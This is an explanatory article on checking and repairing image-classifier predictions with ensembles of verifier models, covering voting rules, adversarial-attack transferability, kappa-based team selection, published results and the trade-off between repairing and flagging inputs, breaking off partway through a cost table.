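# Ensemble-based verification and repair of classifier predictions

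## How one model can check and correct another

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck" for a photograph, or one of several dozen types for a road sign. Ensemble-based verification checks a classifier's predictions while it is in use. The operator runs other models, trained separately for the same task, on the same input and compares the results. The classifier being checked is the target model, and the models that check it are verifiers. The verification ensemble is the group of verifiers, sometimes including the target model, whose combined outputs determine what happens to a prediction. If the outputs agree, the system passes on the target model's label. If they disagree, the system either repairs the prediction by substituting the ensemble's label, or flags the input by withholding any label and handing the input to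 a person or a fallback system.

Nobody knows the correct label when an input arrives, so the check has to depend on whether the models agree. Agreement is good evidence only if the models tend not to make the same mistake on the same input.

### Equal accuracy, different boundaries

A typical classifier outputs a vector of probabilities, one per class, which add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, used a DenseNet neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. For one photograph of a horse, the network gave "horse" a probability of 0.983, which left 0.017 for the other nine classes together.

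Each such photograph is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. A classifier divides that space into regions, one or more per class, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes. Training determines which side of the boundary the training examples should fall on, but leaves much of the boundary's position between those examples undetermined.

Suppose a program has to tell ponies from horses by height alone. In the training data, every pony is shorter than 140 cm and every horse is taller than 150 cm, so any threshold between those heights fits the data perfectly. One training run might set the threshold at 142 cm and another at 148 cm. If the test data contain ten ponies and ten horses between 142 and 148 cm, the first program gets the ponies wrong and the second gets the horses wrong. The two programs are equally accurate, but they disagree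 on all twenty animals and share no errors.

Neural networks have far more freedom than a single threshold, and random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the network's design all affect where the boundary ends up. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) measures this variation with "decision boundary variability", the probability that two training runs of the same network predict different classes for an input. This is a disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models disagree. Accuracy limits it only loosely. If two models are each right on 95% of 10,000 test images, each makes 500 errors. Those could be the same 500 images or 1,000 different ones, so the disagreement rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

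Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019) reasoned that an attack which pushes an image across the target model's decision boundary may leave it on the correct side of other models' boundaries. In *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, they gathered ten CIFAR-10 verifiers of various designs to check the target model. The verifiers' accuracies ranged from 90.6% to 97.3%, compared with 94.8% for the target model.

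### One photograph, three outcomes

Wei and Liu ran a photograph of a horse through their XEnsemble system. Three verifiers, ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers, voted on each prediction. They differed in design from the target model. Wei and Liu tested the original photograph and then versions that various attacks had changed slightly. One attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the target model's error, then shifts each pixel one small step in that direction. The basic iterative method repeats this in several smaller steps.

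| Version of the photograph | Target model | ResNet-20 | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | horse | horse | horse | horse | accept "horse" |
| One-step attack | bird | horse | horse | horse | repair to "horse" |
| Iterative attack | bird | bird | deer | frog | flag |

The iterative attack fooled every model, and ResNet-20 made the same error as the target model. The system avoided a wrong answer because the three verifiers each predicted a different wrong label, so no label had a majority.

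A repair can also fail. Under a slower attack that searches for a very small effective change, the target model labelled the image "airplane". The same three verifiers returned "horse", "airplane" and "horse", which gave a correct repair. A second team, with 32, 56 and 110 layers, returned "cat", "horse" and "cat", so the system replaced one wrong label with another. The teams also differed on a picture of a mobile phone, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The first team's verifiers disagreed and the system flagged the picture, while two members of the second team agreed on "dog". Wei and Liu had chosen the first team for its low kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, and the second at random. A single example of each case doesn't show how often it happens, but the examples do show that the outcome depends on which models are on the team. They also show that a confident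 repair can be wrong without any sign of the error, as can an accepted label when the verifiers repeat the target model's mistake.

### How the votes are counted

"Agreement" can mean several things when there are more than two models. Under majority voting, a label wins only if more than half of the models predict it. Under plurality voting, the label with the most votes wins, however few it has. *Diversity and Adjudication* (Boiten, 2015) compares this to British parliamentary elections. Unanimous voting accepts a label only if every model predicts it. Averaged voting, also called soft voting, averages the models' probability vectors instead of counting their labels, and picks the class with the highest average.

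These rules can part ways on a single input. Take a target model and three verifiers, all with a vote, and only three classes:

| Model | horse | deer | dog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | deer |
| Verifier A | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | deer |
| Verifier B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | horse |
| Verifier C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | dog |
| Average | 0.505 | 0.27 | 0.225 | horse |

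Plurality voting picks "deer", with two votes of four. Majority voting needs three votes, so it flags the input, as does unanimous voting. Averaged voting picks "horse", because verifier B gives it a score close to 1, while the two votes for "deer" were decided by small margins. If verifier C's scores change to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, "deer" has three votes and wins by majority, but unanimous voting still flags the input and the average still favours "horse".

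Such splits occur in practice. Chow and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog so that the target model labelled it "airplane", then ran all ten verifiers on it. Four predicted "dog", four "cat", one "truck" and one "frog", so no label had a majority. Averaging the predicted probabilities broke the tie in favour of "cat", with an average of only 0.37, because the "cat" predictions were generally more confident than the "dog" ones. A rule that flagged any image without a majority label would have withheld this wrong answer.

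Averaging therefore depends on confidence figures reflecting how likely each answer is to be correct. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, point out that a high probability does not always indicate a correct answer. They also tried weighting the models according to how dangerous each one's typical errors are. For example, reading a 20 limit as a 70 limit matters more than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing. Wei and Liu instead measured agreement by the distance between two probability vectors, calculated as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. This distance ranges from 0 for identical vectors to 2 for vectors with no overlap.

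Counting votes in stages creates another problem, because the answer with the most votes can lose. XEnsemble can also clean an image in several ways and send every cleaned copy to every verifier, so three copies and three verifiers yield nine predictions. In Boiten's example, three groups vote 1-1-1, 1-2-2 and 1-2-2. Answer 1 has five of the nine votes, but answer 2 wins because it has the majority in two of the three groups.

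### Spare hardware and spare programs

Engineers used majority voting among machines long before anyone applied it to classifiers. In triple modular redundancy, three identical circuits perform the same computation and a simple voting circuit outputs the majority result. The Czechoslovak computer SAPO used this arrangement in the 1950s. Three are needed for the same reason that an old sailors' rule was to take one chronometer or three to sea, but never two. If two clocks differ, a sailor can tell that there is a fault but not which clock has it. A third clock makes it possible to outvote the faulty one, provided that only one has failed.

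Identical copies protect against random faults such as a burnt-out component, but not against a design mistake, which every copy contains. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification without contact with each other, and the system runs all the programs and votes on their outputs. They conjectured that independent work would make identical faults in two programs much rarer. If three programs return three different answers, at least two must be wrong, and Boiten argues that an explicit error signal may then be better for dependability than quietly picking one answer.

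Researchers have applied both the method and the distinction between copies and versions to neural networks. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) considers two networks whose outputs must match. If the networks are identical, a mismatch can only come from the hardware, for instance a bit flipped by radiation. Comparing networks that are built differently can also reveal their systematic errors, but it adds "undecided" as a possible result. Gao and colleagues used three versions, the image networks AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. Under their majority rule, the system gives no output when all three networks disagree.

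### The arithmetic behind the hope

Suppose a task has two classes and three models each err on a share p of inputs. Suppose also that they have failure independence, meaning that one model's error on an input makes another model's error no more likely. The majority is wrong in two cases:

- Exactly two models err, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The 3 is there because any of the three could be the one that is right.
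- All three err, with probability p³.

The sum is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.1 this gives 0.027 + 0.001, so if each of the three models is wrong on 10% of inputs, their vote is wrong on 2.8%. All three are wrong together on 0.1% of inputs, so a system that required unanimity would give a wrong label on only 0.1%. Its answer rate, the share of inputs that receive a label, would be 73%, and it would flag the remaining 27%.

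With more classes, the majority is wrong even less often, because two wrong models may choose different labels. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the majority would be wrong on about 0.3% of inputs, and the system would flag about 2.5%. Real errors are not spread evenly, though. In the dog example, four of the ten verifiers chose "cat" and none chose "ship".

All of these figures assume that the models' errors are independent, because the terms p² and p³ come from multiplying probabilities. If the three models fail on exactly the same inputs, the vote on a two-class task is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single model. If errors always occur in pairs, with two models wrong and the third right, the majority is wrong on 15% of inputs, more often than any single model.

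Under this formula, voting reduces the error rate only when p, each model's error rate, is below 0.5. At p = 0.6, the majority is wrong on 64.8% of inputs. An attack that fools most of the verifiers can push p above 0.5 even if every model is accurate on normal data.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, bound the accuracy of a voting rule without assuming that the models' errors are independent. The lower limit is the share of cases in which all the models are right, and the upper limit is the share in which at least one is. In the two-class example these are 72.9% and 99.9%, and majority voting reaches 97.2%. No rule that chooses among the models' labels can recover a correct answer that none of them gave. Averaging the models' class scores is not bound by the upper limit, because a class that every model ranked second can have the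 highest average.

Voting can still help when errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports correlated faults among 48 AI-written programs, yet majority votes by groups of three cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. For such cases, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the fraction of the gain expected under independence that voting achieves.

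### What can go wrong with an input

An ordinary error is a wrong prediction on an unaltered input of the kind the model was trained for, such as labeling a blurred photograph of a deer "horse". The right class is one the model can predict, so the error can be repaired.

An out-of-distribution input comes from outside the range of the training data. For example, a picture of a mobile phone has no correct label in a classifier whose ten classes are all animals and vehicles, so a verification system can at most flag it.

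An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The attacker looks for the smallest change that moves the input across the decision boundary. "Smallest" may refer to the number of pixels changed, the overall distance between the two images, or the largest change in any one pixel. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Adversarial examples still have a correct label, so repair is again possible, but the errors are now deliberate. They also tend to fool models other than the one they were made for. This property, called transferability, makes the models' failures less independent.

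The outcome of an attack depends on how much the attacker knows. Wei and Liu distinguish three levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker has full access to the target model but does not know about the verifiers. At the middle level, the attacker also knows some of the verifiers. At the highest level, the attacker knows everything. An adaptive attacker uses this full knowledge to design an attack against the whole system.

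The usual names for these levels can be confusing. Wei and Liu call the lowest level "black-box" because the defence is hidden from the attacker, even though the attacker can inspect the target model. Chow and colleagues use the same term for an attacker who can only send inputs to the target model and read its predictions. A defence that "withstands black-box attacks" may have been tested against either kind of attacker, and neither kind knows about the verifiers.

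### Three success rates

In *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019) score a defence with three rates. The prevention success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up with the correct label. The detection success rate is the share that the system flagged but could not repair. The defence success rate is the sum of the two.

Flagged inputs count as successes in the sum, so a system that flagged every input would have a defence success rate of 100% without classifying anything. Wei and colleagues regard detection alone as too passive for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where they argue that an interruption may be intolerable. They therefore also track false positives, such as normal inputs that the system classified correctly but still flagged.

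Adding the share of flagged images to the share of correctly labelled ones can make a verified system look more accurate than it is, even when there is no attack. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, Wei and Liu list 96.04% for their best team of verifiers and 94.84% for the target model alone. The 96.04% consists of 94.12% correctly labelled images and 1.92% flagged ones, so the verified system labelled slightly fewer images correctly than the target model did.

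## The case for automatic repair by diverse verifiers

A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology made the fullest case for automatic repair. It built three systems in 2019 and 2020: MODEF, by Chow and colleagues; the cross-layer ensemble, by Wei and colleagues; and XEnsemble, by Wei and Liu. The group wanted a defence that keeps a classifier working during an attack.

Because accurate models have different decision boundaries, an attack designed for the target model should leave some verifiers unaffected and push the rest towards different wrong classes. If so, more models will agree on the correct label than on any wrong one, and a vote will recover it.

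Much of the appeal is practical, because the operator doesn't have to retrain the target model and can often download verifiers instead of training them. Verifiers also need no examples of attacks, whereas adversarial training, the usual alternative, retrains the target model on examples of known attacks and may not help against new ones.

### How far a wrong label travels

The dangerous case for this argument is an attack that produces the same wrong label everywhere.

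Much of the evidence for this view comes from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016). They picked 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then attacked each network and showed the altered photographs to the other four. Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, transferred easily. Under the stronger method, the other networks labelled only 5% to 39% of the photographs correctly. In targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, the other networks might still be wrong, but they almost never gave the label the attacker had chosen.

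The same study found that the gradients of different networks, the directions in which a small change to the input raises each network's error fastest, are close to perpendicular. Wei and Liu rely on this kind of difference when they argue that one change cannot steer a diverse team. But Liu and colleagues also found that the networks' decision boundaries align well. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) also found that boundaries lie close together in every kind of direction they measured, and that two models share a significant fraction of the space that adversarial examples occupy. They still thought defences against transferred attacks might be possible, because they could construct cases in which no transfer occurs.

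Transfer depends heavily on how much the attack changes the image. Liu and colleagues altered pixels by about 23 brightness levels out of 255 on average (as a root mean square). When they kept the average below 2 levels, the examples still fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly. In XEnsemble's CIFAR-10 tests, the one-step attack changed each pixel by about 4 levels and the basic iterative attack by at most 2, so the changes were in the range where transfer tends to be weak.

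Transfer also depends on the attack and the models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the one-step attack was the least reliable at fooling its own target, while an iterative attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. The paper suggests that the attacks that best fool their own target may transfer worst. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) covers all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet models. Examples made for the older VGG networks fooled many other models, while those made for most recent networks may transfer only within the same family. Resizing an altered image made transfer much less likely. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also describes weaker transfer across varied architectures. These findings favour verifiers from different families and give some reason to clean or reshape the input before passing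 it to the verifiers.

However, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that, under its model of how the data arise, if two classifiers rarely disagree, some input changes must fool both. Accurate verifiers must therefore share some weak points with the target model. The theorem does not establish whether an attacker who looks only at the target model will find those points. An attacker who can practise on several models has a better chance. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that training an attack on three classifiers instead of one raised targeted success on unfamiliar ImageNet classes by 10% on average.

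### Choosing the team

All three systems start with a pool of models trained for the target model's task. Chow and colleagues had ten for CIFAR-10 and ten for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Wei and Liu checked a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 with five ResNets, which had 20, 32, 44, 56 and 110 layers. They ask for verifiers about as accurate as the target model and warn against teams of only weaker ones, although all five of their ResNets (91.8% to 92.8%) were slightly less accurate than the DenseNet (94.84%).

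A pool of N models contains 2^N − N − 1 possible teams of two or more, which is 26 for five models and 1,013 for ten. To rank them, the group used kappa, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance. In its standard form,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of inputs that get the same label from both models. The chance agreement, p_e, is what would result if each model handed out its labels at random but in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for models that always agree, 0 for models that agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative for models that agree less than that.

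Suppose two models label the same 100 images:

| | Model B: horse | Model B: deer | Model B: dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: horse | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Model A: deer | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Model A: dog | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

The two models agree on the 70 images along the diagonal, so p_o = 0.70. Multiplying their shares for each class and adding the products gives p_e = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34. Kappa is therefore 0.36/0.66, or about 0.55. If both models had labelled 80% of the images "horse" and 10% each "deer" and "dog", chance agreement would be 0.66, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.12.

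All three Georgia Tech papers print this formula with a minus sign in p_e instead of the multiplication in the standard form. This is probably a misprint. Since each model's shares add up to one, the minus sign would make p_e zero for every pair, and kappa would equal plain agreement.

Wei and Liu list kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 for their CIFAR-10 models. The values are this low because the group calculates kappa on "negative examples", which Chow and colleagues define as test images on which the models' predictions are inconsistent. Such low values would be impossible on the full test set. The DenseNet is right on 94.84% of test images and ResNet-20 on 91.84%, so both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 86.7%, which puts their kappa at about 0.85 or higher.

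A team's score is the average kappa over all its pairs of models, and XEnsemble counts the target model as a member. For the DenseNet with ResNet-20, ResNet-44 and ResNet-56, the six pairs have kappas of 0.382, 0.408, 0.440, 0.435, 0.452 and 0.464, which average 0.430. The system keeps a list of teams that score below a threshold and can draw one at random for each input, so an attacker cannot be sure which models will vote.

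XEnsemble uses "best kappa" to mean the team with the lowest kappa, while MODEF uses it to mean the most accurate team on the low-kappa list.

### From one photograph to a label

When an image arrives, XEnsemble processes it in four steps:

1. It makes several cleaned copies. For CIFAR-10, one copy goes through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. Another is rotated by 12 degrees. A third goes through a "non-local means" filter, which averages similar patches from across the image.
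2. It sends the copies to every model on the team and collects all the predictions.
3. It ranks the predictions by the L1 distance between each verifier's probability vector and the target model's, and uses confidence to break near-ties.
4. It outputs a label if agreement passes a preset level, and otherwise flags the image.

An attacker chooses exactly which pixels to alter and by how much. The cleaning step applies the same filter to the whole image, which can disrupt that pattern and still leave a recognisable horse. Without verifiers, the median filter alone raised the DenseNet's average accuracy on attacked images from near zero to 71.5%. Its accuracy ranged from 38% to 89% depending on the attack, which is why Wei and Liu combine several filters, but the three-filter combination averaged slightly less, at 68.6%.

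Suppose the target model's probabilities for horse, bird and deer are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and a verifier's are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The L1 distance between them is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.16. If an attack changes the target model's probabilities to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 while the verifier's stay the same, the distance rises to 0.85 + 0.84 + 0.01 = 1.70. A large distance therefore signals a problem, but it does not show which model is right. XEnsemble's published algorithm compares the ranking with a threshold but does not specify how the ranking yields a replacement label. In Wei and Liu's worked examples, the replacement is the label predicted by a majority of the verifiers.

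MODEF cleans images with two denoising autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a picture from a noisy copy. One was trained on blurry random noise and the other on scattered black and white dots. Every verifier receives both reconstructions. MODEF averages the verifiers' probabilities for each reconstruction and takes the label from the more confident average. Wei and colleagues also tried giving only the target model a cleaned copy and giving the verifiers the original.

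The result of a repair can depend heavily on which verifiers are chosen. On the attacked image of a horse, Wei and Liu's low-kappa team restored the label "horse", while their random team changed it to "cat". Of the five verifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 predicted "horse", ResNet-32 and ResNet-110 predicted "cat", and ResNet-44 repeated the target model's prediction of "airplane". Of the ten possible teams of three, three would restore "horse", three would output "cat" and four would flag the image.

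Kappa was a useful warning sign here. ResNet-32 and ResNet-110, which both predicted "cat", have the highest kappa of any pair in the pool, 0.507. The successful team has the lowest average kappa of all ten three-verifier teams (0.430) and the unsuccessful team has the highest (0.456), but the differences that determine this ranking are small.

### Results when the attacker knows only the target model

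For each attack, Wei and Liu took the first 100 test images that the target model classified correctly and altered them to fool that model. They ran eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. Three were untargeted, and the other eight used four targeted methods, each run once against the most likely wrong class and once against the least likely class. The attacker knew nothing about the verifiers. This restriction matters because the defence failed completely against an attacker who knew all of them.

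With 100 images, a rate near 87% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. All eleven attacks used the same selection rule, so averaging over them does not make the results as reliable as 1,100 separate images would.

Wei and Liu give separate repair and flag rates for each attack. Averaging them produces this picture:

| System | Correct label | Flagged | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
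| CIFAR-10: target model alone | 3.4% | – | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10: best single verifier | 68.2% | – | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-10: best-kappa team | 81.7% | 5.4% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-10: the same team with input cleaning | 87.4% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| ImageNet: target model alone | 1.4% | – | 98.6% |
| ImageNet: best single verifier | 88.9% | – | 11.1% |
| ImageNet: best-kappa team | 83.2% | 11.1% | 5.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results are the strongest evidence for repair. Single verifiers were right on 64% to 68% of attacked images, while the best-kappa team had a defence success rate of 87.1%. Most of that improvement came from giving images the correct label rather than flagging them. Adding input cleaning raised the rate to 97.1% for the eleven attacks. Wei and Liu's reported figure of 97.5% also includes two tests on pictures from outside the ten classes, more than 99% of which the system flagged.

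The case for repair is weaker on ImageNet. The best single verifier labelled more attacked images correctly than the team did, and the team's advantage was that it flagged many images it would otherwise have mislabelled. The accuracy figures for attacked images are also higher than they would be on a random sample, because those images all came from photographs that the target model had originally classified correctly, which were easier than average. The four verifiers were right on 79% to 89% of the attacked images but only 67% to 73.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

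Chow and colleagues report similar results for MODEF. Without denoisers, its verification ensemble correctly labelled 89% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and flagged none. With denoisers, it correctly labelled 93% and flagged another 2%. The two methods had different weaknesses. One attack makes large changes to a few pixels to try to make the classifier predict the least likely class. Against this attack, the verifiers repaired 54% of images and flagged none, while the denoisers alone repaired 31% and flagged another 58%. On ImageNet, though, cleaning the images did not help on average. Wei and colleagues report an average defence success rate of 95.1% for the models alone and 94.1% when they rotated the image first.

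These systems also compared well with retraining. In Wei and Liu's table, a DenseNet retrained on attacks from projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong iterative method with a random starting point, labelled an average of 72% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 87.4% for the full XEnsemble. A detector called NIC, which can only flag images, scored 96.9%, within a point of XEnsemble's total score. Whether XEnsemble is much better than NIC depends on how much a correct label is worth compared with a flag.

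### Where the wrong labels went

Wei and Liu also measured how often an attack that fooled the target model led another model to the same wrong label. Averaged over the eleven attacks, the rate was 13% to 16% for a single verifier and 4.6% for the best-kappa team. The team's rate was zero for seven of the attacks but 23.5% for the one-step attack.

The one-step attack results do not fit the claim that models make different mistakes. ResNet-20 mislabelled 36 of the 100 photographs, and on 30 of them it gave the same wrong label as the target model. For the other four verifiers, the overlap was at least as large. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) separated transferred attacks into "same mistakes" and "different mistakes". They found that most were the same, although a substantial share were different. They attribute the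 difference to patterns that help a network predict the class but mean nothing to a person. Networks that use such a pattern in different ways tend to make different mistakes.

The claim holds much better for targeted attacks. When a slow optimising attack aimed at the least likely class, ResNet-20 mislabelled 24 photographs but assigned the attacker's label to only two. Attacks that aim at an implausible label are easier for the verifiers to handle.

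The repair can fail even when no verifier repeats the target model's error. Under the few-pixel attack on the least likely class, the attacker's label never transferred to the best-kappa team, but the team still mislabeled 25% of images because its members agreed on another wrong class. Wei and Liu acknowledge that low transferability doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Did kappa pick the right teams?

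The systems' results show the value of kappa less clearly than the value of voting. On CIFAR-10, the team with the best kappa, 0.430, scored 87.1%, while a "random" team of ResNet-20, ResNet-44 and ResNet-110 scored 79.6%. But the random team's kappa was almost the same, at 0.435, the third lowest of the ten three-verifier teams. A team of all five verifiers had a higher kappa, 0.453, and still scored higher than the random team, at 83.7%.

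Kappas ranged more widely on MNIST. Chow and colleagues' pairwise values average about 0.45 for their best team, which repaired 89% of attacked digits. Two other teams had averages near 0.7 and repaired 70% and 76%. However, the best team included a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that works differently from a neural network, and this model classified 88% of attacked digits correctly by itself. The benefit may have come mainly from including one verifier that the attacks barely affected.

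For ImageNet, Wei and colleagues attribute the best scores to a team of three verifiers, while Wei and Liu attribute the same scores to a team of all four, so it is unclear which team performed best.

These comparisons support testing teams before using them, but they give little reason to choose between teams whose kappas differ by a few hundredths. They also leave open whether a low kappa means that models fail independently.

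### What repair does to ordinary inputs

Most inputs to most classifiers are not adversarial examples, so a verification system also has to leave correct predictions alone. The Georgia Tech group reports an improvement on non-adversarial inputs too, but its ImageNet figures, like those for CIFAR-10, include flagged images. The best-kappa team's 80.5% consists of 67% of images labelled correctly and 13.5% flagged, while the unprotected model labelled 69.5% correctly. Wei and colleagues list the same 80.5% as accuracy without separating out the flagged images.

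| System, on unattacked images | Correct label | Flagged | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: target model alone | 94.84% | – | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10: best-kappa team | 94.12% | 1.92% | 3.96% |
| CIFAR-10: the same team with input cleaning | 88.84% | 5.62% | 5.54% |
| ImageNet: target model alone | 69.5% | – | 30.5% |
| ImageNet: best-kappa team | 67.0% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| ImageNet: the same team with input cleaning | 71.5% | 17.5% | 11.0% |

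Wei and Liu's tables contain two small errors. The flag rate listed for CIFAR-10 with cleaning repeats the total, so the 5.62% here is the total minus the correct labels. The ImageNet figures with cleaning add up to 89%, not the printed 90%.

Without cleaning, the teams gave fewer wrong labels than the target model on both datasets, but also fewer correct ones, so the benefit on ordinary images came from withholding answers. Cleaning helped on ImageNet, where the system raised correct labels by two percentage points over the target model and cut wrong labels by almost two thirds. It made results worse on CIFAR-10, where the system behind the 97.5% headline figure gave six percentage points fewer correct labels on ordinary photographs than the target model, flagged more than one in twenty and still gave slightly more wrong labels.

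Whether that is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. If only the number of correct labels matters, the best-kappa team without cleaning beats the unprotected DenseNet once attackers alter about 1% of inputs, and the team with cleaning beats it at nearly 7%. Cleaning gives the team more correct labels than it would get without cleaning only if attackers alter almost half of all inputs. An operator who cares more about avoiding wrong labels would prefer cleaning at about 14%.

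MODEF's verification ensemble improved ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the target model's 94.84% to 96.08%, without flagging any images. Its best verifier alone would have reached 97.25%. On MNIST, the ensemble lowered accuracy from the target model's 99.43% to 98.88%.

### Votes weighted by danger

In their 2025 traffic-sign system, Gao and colleagues gave more weight to models whose typical errors are less dangerous. They assigned each possible confusion 0 points if it was harmless, 1 if it was minor and 10 if it could cause a serious accident. A model's risk is its average number of points per image, and its safety score is 1/(1 + risk).

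The three networks were trained on a German collection of 43 sign types, and half of the test images were used to set their weights in the ensemble. AlexNet's safety score was 92.02%, which corresponds to a risk of 0.087. VGG16 had a risk of 0.036 and EfficientNetB0 0.019. Each model's weight is proportional to one divided by its risk, which gives AlexNet 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573. The system multiplies each model's probabilities by its weight, adds the results and always outputs the class with the highest total.

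This weighted average correctly classified 98.40% of unaltered signs from the other half of the test set, compared with 98.13% for EfficientNetB0 alone, and reduced the most dangerous errors from 17 to 11. Weights that the language model GPT-4o suggested gave slightly higher accuracy, 98.50%, but left 13 of these errors.

The attacks used fresh splits of the data. The one-step attack, which changed pixels by up to 3% of their range, did little damage, and the weighted average still classified 98.15% of signs correctly. PGD with the same limit did much more damage, reducing the three networks to between 47% and 57% accuracy and every voting method to between 60% and 63%. The voting methods differed far more in the kinds of errors they made. Majority voting made 338 dangerous errors and the weighted average made 48, though their overall accuracy was nearly the same. Part of this gap may come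 from how the experiments handled three-way disagreements, in which majority voting fell back on AlexNet, the least safe of the three networks.

The comparison with single networks under attack is flawed because the system and EfficientNetB0 were evidently tested on different altered images. When the models vote with labels instead of probabilities, EfficientNetB0's weight of 0.573 exceeds the other two combined, so the weighted vote should always match its prediction. The two had identical results on unaltered signs, but under PGD the weighted vote scored 60.74% and EfficientNetB0 55.47%. This makes it hard to tell how much of the system's advantage came from voting. The comparison between voting methods does not have this problem if all of them were tested on the same images.

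### Newer versions of the idea

Recent theory clarifies when repair should work. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies the "Rashomon set", the many different models that fit a dataset almost equally well. If an attack fools such models independently, the probability that it fools a majority falls exponentially as the team grows. Chow and colleagues had earlier given an example of the same reasoning, in which five independent classifiers that are each 70% accurate reach 83.7% by majority vote, and 101 reach 99.9%. The 2025 paper adds a similar result for models whose failures are weakly correlated, so complete independence is not necessary. But an operator cannot assume that the correlation will be weak, because under the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, most of the verifiers' errors matched the target model's.

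Newer methods for choosing teams also use measures other than kappa. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses "focal diversity" to select groups of language models. It takes each member in turn as the reference, scores how different the team's errors are relative to that member, and averages the scores. This measures errors more directly than kappa, which needlessly penalizes two models for agreeing on correct answers.

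*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) applies focal diversity to models that answer questions about images, together with a measure of how similarly the models represent their inputs. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, several teams of two to four models beat the full team of six, and most of the smaller teams beat the best single model. With 20 models, the selection method picks one of 1,048,555 possible teams in under a minute. These results concern ordinary questions, not attacks, but they agree with Wei and Liu's finding that a larger team is not necessarily better.

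Other designs build the diversity into training. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), each classifier learns from a different subset of the input's features. For every prediction, the system picks some classifiers at random, adds their probability vectors and outputs the class with the highest total. An attacker then has to cross several decision boundaries without knowing which classifiers the system will pick.

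*Learning to Verify* (November 2026) also checks predictions separately but does not repair them. It trains one verifier, partly on deliberately difficult examples, to accept or reject a fixed classifier's predictions.

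## The case for flagging doubtful predictions instead of repairing them

The argument for flagging is that a disagreement between the ensemble and the target model shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. On this view, flagging the input is safer than repairing the prediction, which assumes that the ensemble's label is better.

Flagging has drawbacks too. It takes up someone's time, delays the answer, and discards the target model's label even when that label was right. The better choice therefore depends on how much harm errors and flags do.

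### Chow's rule

The standard method for deciding when to flag a prediction is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow (not the Chow of MODEF) worked out for character-recognition machines in the 1950s. Suppose a correct label carries no penalty, a wrong label carries a penalty of W and a flag carries a penalty of F. If the probability that the label is wrong is r, answering has an expected penalty of rW, so the system should flag whenever rW exceeds F, which means whenever r exceeds F/W. If the penalty for a wrong label is ten times the penalty for a flag, the system should flag every input with more than a 10% chance of error.

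Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs. On 600 of them its chance of error is 1%, on 250 it is 8%, on 100 it is 30% and on 50 it is 60%. With F = 1 and W = 10, different thresholds give these results:

| Flag if the chance of error exceeds | Answer rate | Wrong labels among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| never flag | 100% | 8.6% | 860 |
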